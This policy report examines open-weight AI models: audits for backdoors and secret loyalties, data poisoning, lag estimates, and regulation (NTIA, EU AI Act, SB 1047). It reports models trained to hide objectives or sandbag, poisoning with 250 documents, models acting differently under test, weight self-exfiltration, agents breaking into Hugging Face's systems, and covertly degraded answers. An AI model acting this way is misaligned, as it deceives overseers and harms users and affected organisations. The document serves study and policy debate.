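These results are less encouraging than the view in *AI Integrity* that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that other tests miss. Access to the weights may still help in simple cases. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, though attackers can defeat the method. A loyalty that depends on the model's own judgment might have no trigger phrase to recover.

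Investigators can find a hidden objective when they have enough access. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams with varying access then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found the hidden objective. Finding one objective in one model doesn't show that auditors would find a loyalty that a capable attacker had designed to evade them.

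A developer can also have a model examined without publishing it, by giving auditors the weights privately. But in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) privately gave auditors five models, some of which were hiding their abilities. The auditors, who did not know how the models had been trained, classified only one correctly in the first round and two in the second. In a real audit, a developer could also provide the training data and records, which companies that publish weights often leave out.

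Private auditors could also examine the models a company uses for its own research. Outsiders could not inspect those models unless the company released their weights too, and even then they might discover a secret loyalty too late. CrowdStrike reported its findings ten months after DeepSeek released R1, when nobody could have recalled the copies. A similar delay could be far too long if a secretly loyal model were helping to train its successor.

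### Other ways to expose a loyalty

A published specification reveals any loyalty that a company admits to and gives outsiders a standard to test the model against. For example, if a company promises that its model won't favor its owner, but the model searches for the owner's opinions, that is evidence of a problem even before anyone knows the cause. But an attacker won't write a secret loyalty into the specification, and a model with such a loyalty can still follow the specification in every test.

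Training records could help investigators find out where a loyalty came from. *AI Integrity* recommends that companies:

- keep training data in storage that nobody can secretly alter;
- log the source of the data and every later change to it;
- require several people to approve changes to the data and the release of new models;
- record which AI system produced each piece of artificial training data.

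If DeepSeek had such records, they might show whether it trained R1 on deliberately faulty code for Tibetan customers or only on political material.

Auditors can also search the records. Lamerton and Roger's tests of model outputs largely missed the loyalties they had planted, but they found that monitoring the training data could identify the harmful examples even when these were a small share of the total. Forethought expects that audits without a reliable record of all the training data will eventually be insufficient. It thinks companies will more likely than not have such a record by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, partly because advanced AI could help build it. If a company waits too long, however, the model it uses to build the record might already have a secret loyalty.

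Even complete training records might not expose a secret loyalty. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters, and so few documents would be hard to find in a frontier model's training data. Some harmful examples also look innocent, even to someone who knows what the attack is meant to do. Saving every stage of training would take an enormous amount of storage. Repeating a training run may not produce exactly the same model, which makes tampering harder to prove.

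The reliability of audits and records depends on who controls them. A chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty in a model might choose friendly auditors, show them a version without the loyalty, or override the rule requiring several people to approve changes. Independent auditors would be better protected if the law gave them access and the executive could not dismiss them. If a government chose the auditors, it might likewise pick friendly ones to hide a loyalty to its own leaders.

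Buying from several suppliers requires less cooperation from developers. *AI Integrity* suggests that the American government buy models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so that officials can use each model to check the others' work. This would be most useful for important decisions where officials can compare the answers, since using three models for everything would cost more and produce many harmless disagreements. The government wouldn't have to ask any of the companies to publish its weights, but it would need to know whether they had trained their models on one another's outputs.

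## Do open weights spread power in practice?

A government that buys models from three companies still depends on those companies to keep selling. Someone who has downloaded a model can go on using it whatever its developer decides. That independence is real, but a frontier developer's power also comes from its chips, its data and the models it has not released.

### What a downloader gains

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued for open models in 2024. It called the concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI and argued that only decentralizing access to the technology and its use can reduce that risk. Without open models, it warned, schools, charities and small businesses might face "a single corporate offer". They could never afford to train a new model, but adapting an existing one is often much cheaper. It cited Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization that uses open-source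 technology to build AI that preserves the Māori language.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open weights give more people a say in what a model may do, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this for every customer. Some researchers simulate human behavior, including abusive speech, which most closed models would refuse to produce. Closed developers also retire old models regularly, so a scientist may be unable to repeat last year's experiment. Researchers can avoid both problems by downloading a model's weights.

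Open models are also cheaper to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cost, at advertised prices, of cyber tasks that both models in each pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12.

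Independence from an AI supplier can matter a great deal in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A company has an obvious reason not to rely on a developer whose agents are attacking it.

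### What stays concentrated

Downloading a model is free, but running a large one is expensive. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is by far the largest open-weight model, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding them would take 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which would have cost more than half a million dollars in 2025. People at home have to use smaller models, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts up to a year behind the frontier.

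An organization that downloads a model but lacks enough chips to run it can rent them from a cloud company. Chatham House acknowledges that AI customers indirectly pay a very small group of such companies. Specialized hosting services also know which models their customers run, and Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could work with these services to monitor use. The organization therefore still depends on a supplier that can monitor its use or refuse service. It can change suppliers more easily, though, because the same weights run on any suitable hardware.

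Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on models, but not among those that supply chips and computing power. They cite David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2023), who argue in *Open (For Business)* that "open" AI can strengthen large companies. For example, Meta and Google created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free software that most developers use to build models. Outsiders improve these tools without pay and learn to build systems that fit the companies' products. They often rent computing power from large companies too.

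This argument is most convincing for chips and cloud services, where a popular open model can bring the largest companies more business. It is less convincing for the models themselves, because Moonshot and Z.ai are not American cloud giants and their cheap models put pressure on American developers' prices. But Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, warns of a two-tier arrangement in which customizable models spread through the economy while a few companies build the frontier systems and help write the rules for them.

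Training is a further barrier. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. By 2026, according to Konwinski, the full cost of a new frontier model had reached billions of dollars, though that figure includes more than the final training runs and isn't directly comparable. Developers of open models also generally can't see how people use their models, while closed developers can learn from customers' conversations and feedback.

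But catching up may take much less computing power than leading. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into an index of capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148 on this index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 scored at its release in August 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the five and a half months between the two releases would explain less than a twofold difference. The rest might come from better engineering, learning from other companies' models, or training aimed at well-known tests.

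### How far behind are open models?

Estimates of the lag mostly range from three to seven months. They compare different abilities, and some use stricter tests than others.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, from many public tests | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

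Epoch found that the best open model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The average gap rises to six months if the open model must score higher than that earlier model.

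AISI gave GLM-5.2 two kinds of cyber test. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on computer networks, which a model has to plan and carry out by itself, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations. It also warns against drawing conclusions about non-cyber abilities.

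The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also tested GLM-5.2 and got similar results. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older (CAISI, 2026).

It isn't clear whether the gap is narrowing, as Hedlin says, or widening, as danielms thinks. AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up on cyber tasks. But Epoch's later estimate is near the top of AISI's new range, and Epoch found that the average lag in general capability had grown from three months to four. After Kimi K3 was announced, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine.

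The true gap may be larger than public tests suggest. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. But the post also notes that private tests may be biased against open models, because the people who run them often use outside hosting services to keep the questions secret, and faults in those services can make open models look worse than they are.

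### What a four-month lag means

The lag is how long ago a closed model reached the open model's current level. It does not predict how soon the open model will reach today's frontier. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60.

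Closing that nine-point gap could take more or less than 3.4 months. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen came in April 2026, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI says it can't tell from its results whether open models will repeat them. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and CAISI reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks but significantly worse than the newest closed models.

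A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. One common measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, Anthropic said this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if the best closed model could complete 16-hour tasks, the best open model could complete 8-hour tasks if it were four months behind, tasks of just under five hours if it were seven months behind, and 4-hour tasks if it were eight months behind.

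AISI, like Astral Codex Ten, sees the months by which open models lag closed ones as time for defenders to prepare, so people who worry about misuse would like the lag to be long. People who fear concentrated power may see it as a head start for whoever controls the closed models, and they would like it to be short.

### Would that lead be enough for a coup?

A lead of one doubling is probably not enough on its own to make a coup possible. In Forethought's example of an obscure change to election law, opposition lawyers with a somewhat weaker model could still notice what the change would do. The plotters would also have to hurry, because after four months their opponents could download a model about as good as the one the plotters started with.

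This reasoning assumes that AI progress stays at its recent pace. If AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible, the leader could make three years of progress in four months, or nine doublings of task length at the recent rate. A developer four months behind could then be limited to tasks 1/512 as long as the leader's. The exact number is unreliable because nobody knows whether the trend would hold, but a lag that looks harmless today could become decisive. Developers of open models might speed up too, though they would probably start later and with fewer chips.

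Comparing open models with released closed models also assumes that the best closed models are the ones people can buy. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company's staff had used a model for three months before its release, an open model four months behind the release would be seven months behind what the staff had. If the company never released the model, the comparison would omit it. Open weights therefore do least to offset a company's exclusive access to the systems it uses internally.

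Even with equal models, the plotters would keep their advantage in computing power. An opposition party might run Kimi K3 on 18 chips while a government or a large company ran its own model on hundreds of thousands.

### Who publishes the strongest open models?

Chinese companies lead in open models. CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. After testing a Moonshot model from November 2025, CAISI had already observed that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

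These releases make people less dependent on American companies. A hospital in Brazil that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines can process medical notes however it likes without OpenAI's permission, and neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off its copy. The releases also give people an alternative if the American companies merge or start refusing foreign customers.

Chinese open-weight models also widen the influence of companies that have to obey the Chinese government. A user can retrain a model to remove a bias, but only after someone has found it, which took ten months with DeepSeek-R1. If the Chinese government forced a company to plant a secret loyalty in a model, that could be even harder to find. Someone who fears a single American project may accept this risk to have another source of AI, but it is harder to accept for someone whose main fear is a powerful state.

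Users of open models also depend on the developer for the next version. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Other companies have kept strong models closed after publishing the weights of earlier ones. The French company Mistral did so with Mistral Large in 2024, and Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Meta's Muse Spark as available only through an API. Users can keep the old weights, but these lose value quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model a year behind can complete tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest model can.

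Some of the Chinese progress may depend on American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a technique called distillation. The researchers have not proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If they are right, American companies could lengthen the lag by making distillation harder.

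Konwinski describes a 2026 policy under which Anthropic's product could give users worse answers without telling them if they seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticized it. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make that decision.

### Could a research commons help?

Konwinski thinks openness needs more than published weights. He proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, staff and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. Researchers could then work at the frontier without joining a private company or waiting for one to publish its weights.

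He compares this with the early internet. Telecommunications companies had good reasons to want a closed network, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems that anyone could build on. The comparison fits software and research methods better than computing power, because each new frontier model requires another enormous training run, while a new website could use the same protocols as everyone else at almost no cost.

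Public projects have struggled to keep up with companies before. BLOOM, released in 2022, involved more than 1,000 researchers and worked in 46 languages, but Chatham House compares it to GPT-3, which was already two years old. Chatham House wants much more public investment and names research institutions and supercomputing centers among the few organizations that could compete with the largest companies.

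Konwinski admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets, but he thinks scarcity could lead researchers to methods that those companies overlook. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 offers some support for this, since it came close to GPT-5's score with much less computing power. However, Moonshot could follow an approach that others had already shown to work.

People who fear misaligned AI could welcome a commons that studied existing models but object to one that trained its own, since the latter would add another frontier developer. Konwinski replies that safety depends on correcting errors, so more of the best researchers should look for them. Much of that work would require access to the strongest closed models rather than a new model.

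## How did safety-minded organizations split over open weights between 2023 and 2025?

Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023 and said it would do the same for new models. Over the next two years, organizations that wanted safe AI gave opposite advice about such releases. Those that wanted limits often cited the risk of misuse, even when they also feared losing control of future AI.

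### A paper, a protest and a statement in autumn 2023

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to publish, "at least initially". Seger and many of her co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), though the paper does not represent their employers' views. Seger and her co-authors worried mainly that malicious people would use such models to build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They also mentioned models that copy their own weights or evade monitoring, but called these abilities "more speculative".

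The paper explains why the usual security argument for open-source software may not apply to AI. Programmers can often fix a bug in published code quickly and easily, but a flaw in a model takes much longer to understand and may have no simple fix.

Seger and colleagues also took concentrated power seriously, but doubted that published weights would do much about it. They separated four things that people mean by "democratizing" AI:

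- **Development:** published weights help most here, because more people can study and modify a model, though few can afford to train one.
- **Use:** people can adapt a model to their needs, but they can also benefit from a system they never run. A supervised laboratory could use a risky drug-discovery system and share the medicines.
- **Profits:** users keep more of the money they make with the model, but its developer can build their best improvements into its own products.
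- **Governance:** published weights help least here, because they give the general public almost no say in how companies or governments make decisions about AI.

For governance, the paper recommends public deliberation, democratically chosen company boards and regulation. For research, it suggests releasing models in stages or giving the weights only to vetted researchers. Because a company might choose researchers who suit its interests, the paper proposes that an independent body decide who gets access. It also suggests paying members of the public to find faults through an API. When OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions, but they revealed little that its own testers hadn't already found.

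On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand an end to what they called "irreversible proliferation". In the press release, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), the organizer, Holly Elmore, said that weights cannot be recalled "even if it becomes clear the model is unsafe". She also objected that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wasn't worried about bad actors getting powerful AI. She wanted regulators to require AI to be safe before it is sold, as they do with medicines and airplanes. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, warned about fraud, propaganda and nonconsensual pornography.

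In the press release, neither Elmore nor Park warned of an AI escaping human control. Some people who feared that outcome disliked the protest's message. In the comments on Elmore's forum post *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, one critic disputed its claim that Meta's current models were "fundamentally unsafe". He expected the Llama models released so far to do more good than harm, and wanted the protesters to say they opposed Meta's policy because of what later models might do. He feared that people would otherwise remember the false alarms when safety advocates proposed laws against extinction risks. Elmore replied that current models were unsafe because people could misuse them, and that future releases would be more unsafe because of what the models themselves could do.

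Another commenter thought Meta was the wrong target. He wrote that three other companies were trying to build extremely powerful AI as fast as they could, while Meta lagged behind. Elmore had also planned to accuse Meta of not being truly open source, since its license restricted users. She dropped that accusation after a critic pointed out that it was the opposite of her main complaint.

Supporters of openness replied at the end of October with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, around the time of the White House's executive order on AI and the British government's AI Safety Summit. The statement eventually collected 1,821 signatures. It accepts that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but says the same is true of closed technology. It calls the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive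 at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power.

The signatories had different reasons for supporting openness. They included the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, but also LeCun and leaders of the French developer Mistral, whose companies benefited from light regulation of open models. According to the statement, the signatories disagreed about how developers should release open-source AI. It presents openness mainly as a way to make AI safer, through independent research, public scrutiny and new developers.

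### What the groups that wanted limits told NTIA

The October 2023 executive order required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, to study powerful models with published weights. The NTIA asked for public comments on 21 February 2024 and counted 332 written replies (NTIA, 2024).

MIRI (2024), which fears extinction, put the loss of human control first. It wanted developers to publish a model's weights only if they could be confident that this would cause no significant harm. It wrote that companies should not be allowed to "impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public".

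But MIRI thought the systems of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, and that their main danger was misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. It counted the value of outside research as a reason to make those models more open. Its fear of misaligned AI therefore applied to later systems, which might copy their own weights to somewhere nobody could monitor them, especially if careless groups were running the systems.

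MIRI recommended different tests for misuse and for dangerous actions a model might take on its own. To test for misuse, an evaluator tries to get the model to help with a dangerous task, using every known method of improving the model's performance. If the evaluator fails, and has good reason to think the model was performing at its full ability, the model may be safe to release. Testing what a model might do on its own is harder, because a capable model may recognize the test and behave differently. MIRI cited an early sign of this in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had released that month.

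MIRI also expected open models to keep catching up. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, seemed about as capable as GPT-3.5 from March 2022, so MIRI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by roughly two years. With that lag, models like the best closed ones of March 2024 might be openly available by early 2026. DeepSeek-R1 came close to the frontier a year before that.

The executive order had set the threshold for oversight at training runs of 10^26 operations. MIRI thought this was adequate for the moment but expected better algorithms to make it outdated. MIRI therefore wanted regulators to have the power to lower the threshold quickly, based on forecasts of the technology as well as its current state.

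The Center for AI Policy, a group in Washington that lobbied for AI safety laws, asked the government to keep the weights of "high-risk AI models" from becoming widely available. It also wanted better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive. The summary of its comment, *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), doesn't specify which danger makes a model high-risk, so people who feared terrorists and people who feared misaligned AI could both ask for this rule.

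The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) wrote to the NTIA about biosecurity, drawing on 25 years of work to prevent pandemics and biological weapons. Its concern would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted.

### What the defenders of openness told NTIA

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group in Washington, made concentrated power central to its case for open models. CDT (2024) listed three benefits, putting "distributing power" before innovation and transparency. It pointed out that the cost of computing tends to concentrate the market for closed models in a few large companies.

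CDT argued that those companies could then gain political and cultural influence as well as money, because they would decide what knowledge and expression their models allowed. Relying on a few models could also harm people those models treat unfairly. If every employer in a city screened applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejected might not find work anywhere in the city.

This is a milder danger than the AI-enabled coups that Forethought described a year later. CDT was worried about markets, speech and discrimination, which legislators already regulate, and its argument did not depend on AI becoming far more capable. But remedies for an uncompetitive market may not be enough to stop a president from seizing power with robot soldiers. CDT also admitted that open source does not always weaken large companies. Google's free mobile operating system and browser gave Apple and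 Microsoft a serious rival, but they also made Google more powerful.

In interviews with CDT, businesses that built products on AI models complained that developers of closed models often changed the models or the terms of service, which made it hard to keep a product stable or honor a contract. A business that fine-tuned a closed model through an API usually could not move the fine-tuned model to another supplier.

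On safety, CDT gave examples of research that had depended on openness:

- Researchers found child sexual abuse images in LAION, a collection of training data that developers of both open and closed models used, because anyone could inspect it.
- Others used Vicuna, a model built on Llama, to discover attacks that also worked on GPT-4.
- A study of racial bias found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in African American English. Because the model was closed, the researchers could not run all their tests on it.

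These examples show that outsiders with good access can find problems that a company has missed or ignored. They are weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because vetted researchers could have done some of this work under a developer's supervision. CDT accepted that fixes may not reach every copy of an open model and called for more research on whether the security benefits of open-source software extend to AI.

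Mozilla (2024) and CDT also organized a joint letter to the Commerce Department urging the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate the publication of open models. According to the summary in Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*, EleutherAI told NTIA that restrictions would be costly and bring little benefit. It argued that people who use a model for a particular purpose are well placed to judge its safety if they can study its internal behavior and check its training data for warning signs.

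Several groups wanted NTIA to consider only "marginal risk". Stanford HAI (2024) defined this as the risk that an open model adds compared with closed models or existing technology such as search engines. For example, if a model explained how to grow a dangerous bacterium but a library book explained it equally well, the model's marginal risk would be small.

MIRI's objection to publishing stronger models is hard to test this way. Researchers can compare a current model with a search engine, but they can't measure the marginal risk of abilities that nobody has yet discovered in it. CDT opposed government restrictions on publication based on what it called "speculative risks" and wanted regulators to show that a release was dangerous, whereas MIRI wanted developers to show that it was safe.

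Some groups working on AI risk did not fit neatly on either side. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, asked the government to set risk categories and match safety measures to test results. But it also feared that overly strict rules would concentrate the market, and that weaker competition would hold back transparency and safety efforts. *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) raises a similar concern about market power and favors open models as a way to offset the dominance of closed ones.

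### Why NTIA chose to monitor

NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the publication of powerful models' weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, or accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict weights "at this time", but to keep the option to restrict certain classes of models later.

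NTIA described how this would work:

1. The government would collect evidence by studying models and their uses, and by tracking a set of indicators for particular risks.
2. It would set a threshold for each indicator. Crossing one would signal that policy might need to change.
3. If the evidence justified it, the government could restrict access to models or use another measure. For a biological risk, for example, it could control the materials needed to make a weapon.

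NTIA also wanted audits of the strongest closed models, which the government would require where it had the authority. Closed models show what open ones will probably be able to do later, so a dangerous result could give officials an early warning. The two-year lag between closed and open models that MIRI estimated would have given them plenty of time to respond. With a lag of about four months, they would have only that long to write and enforce a new rule before a comparable open model was released.

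Defenders of openness got what they wanted in the short term, since developers could keep publishing model weights. NTIA also accepted part of the case for limits by refusing to promise that developers could always do so. But its plan depended on tests that MIRI considered unreliable. At the same time, California's legislators were debating a stricter bill, SB 1047.

### Where the EU's exemption ends

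The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an exemption for open models. The exemption covers developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model.

These developers don't have to prepare the technical documents the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on a model. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, or to practices the Act bans.

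The exemption for models does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Act names both deliberate misuse and problems of human control as risks that deserve attention.

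DeepSeek-R1 falls below the threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is well above it. The Llama model would not qualify anyway, because its license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and others argued for lighter duties on open developers in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). They feared that rules designed for large companies would overwhelm volunteers and small research groups. That November, France, Germany and Italy went further and proposed governing general-purpose models, open or closed, only through codes of conduct that companies would write themselves. Mistral also lobbied against strict rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme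 risks from AI, opposed self-regulation and wanted binding duties for the most capable models.

The final law gave something to both sides by exempting small open developers from most of the paperwork and imposing binding duties on the developers of the largest models. It does not forbid publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, but the duty to manage serious risks may discourage some releases, because a developer will find it hard to reduce a risk it discovers after publishing the weights.

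### DeepSeek-R1, the Action Plan and gpt-oss in 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order that had called for NTIA's report. A Chinese company had released the weights of a near-frontier model, so American restrictions could no longer keep such models private.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, told the Guardian that R1 meant a closer race, which was usually bad for safety, as Bostrom had argued. That April, Forethought's report on coups cited the same model as a sign that AI might become less concentrated.

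Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), which concerned chips rather than weights. He worried that an authoritarian China would overtake the United States in military uses of AI, and wanted stricter controls to keep it from buying millions of advanced chips. If the controls worked, he wrote, only the United States and its allies might have the most powerful models, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Someone who feared that American companies or an American president would gain too much power could see that lasting lead as the danger.

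The White House supported open weights in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. Under the plan, developers would still decide whether to publish their weights, and the government would create a supportive environment for open models. NTIA, which had recommended monitoring a year earlier, would help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them. The plan's main reasons were that open models help start-ups and researchers and could become global standards, so the United States should lead in making them. It did not present open weights as protection against an American government or company becoming too powerful.

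Safety organizations often focused on parts of federal policy other than open weights. Before the plan, ControlAI submitted a licensing proposal that contained no rule on publishing weights. In response to the finished plan, Anthropic welcomed its support for safety research and testing, and asked for tighter chip controls and rules requiring developers to disclose their safety practices.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models two weeks after the plan. Before the release, some safety groups helped check the models rather than campaigning against them. OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, to review how it estimated the models' worst-case risks. OpenAI also tested a maliciously trained version to assess the risk of misuse, but these tests could not show whether careless operators might one day lose control of a much stronger open model.

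OpenAI compared that version with models that were already available, much as supporters of the marginal-risk test had recommended. But when several companies publish models in turn, every release can pass this test if each is only slightly more dangerous than the last, even though the total increase is large. For example, ten releases that each raised some measure of danger by 10% would together raise it by about 160%. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but a company that stopped at the limit might do little good if its competitors continued.

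### What the organizations asked for

The table shows the risk that each document ranks first or opens its argument with. Mozilla's statement mentions both misuse and concentrated power without ranking them.

| Organization | Document | Risk named first | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers from GovAI and elsewhere | *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* | Misuse | Don't publish the riskiest models, at least at first |
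| Protesters at Meta | *Protestors to Meta AI* | Models that prove unsafe after release | Stop publishing weights |
| Mozilla and other signatories | *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* | | Openness, transparency and broad access |
| MIRI | Comment to NTIA | Loss of human control | Publish weights only when confident that this will cause no significant harm |
| CDT | Comment to NTIA | Concentrated economic power | No broad restrictions based on speculative risks |
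| Anthropic | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Chinese military dominance | Stricter controls on chip exports |

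## How did California's SB 1047 set these priorities against each other?

While NTIA was deciding to monitor open weights, California's legislators were debating SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models legally responsible for guarding against catastrophes. Some of that responsibility would have covered copies that other people had altered. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. People who worried about the power of large technology companies campaigned both for and against it.

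### What the final bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same level as in the 2023 executive order, if the computing also cost more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
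- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other comparably grave harms to public safety.

The weapons and cyberattacks on the bill's list of harms are mainly misuse risks, while a model that commits crimes with little oversight could be misaligned. The list does not mention coups or companies with too much power.

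The bill required a developer to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test the model and assess the risks of later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and could not release the model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

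The same limit applied if a company used the model for its own work beyond training and evaluation, so it could not avoid the rules by keeping its best system for its staff. This should have appealed to anyone worried about exclusive access.

The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeated violation. Supporters thought this was mild. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers would need no license or advance permission and would assess their own risks. The bill also would not impose strict liability, which would make developers liable for a catastrophe however careful they had been.

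### One published model and two fine-tunes

Suppose a developer called Alder spends $150 million on computing to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then publishes the weights. A small group called Birch fine-tunes the model to attack power grids, using 10^22 operations, which would cost $7,500 at Alder's price per operation. A large company called Cedar fine-tunes Alder's original model with 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $30 million.

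| | Bill as introduced | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must guard against harm from Birch's version? | Alder | Probably Alder, but it only has to take reasonable care |
| Who must guard against harm from Cedar's version? | Alder | Mainly Cedar, as the developer of a new covered model |
| Which copies must Alder be able to shut down? | Unclear | Only those it controls |

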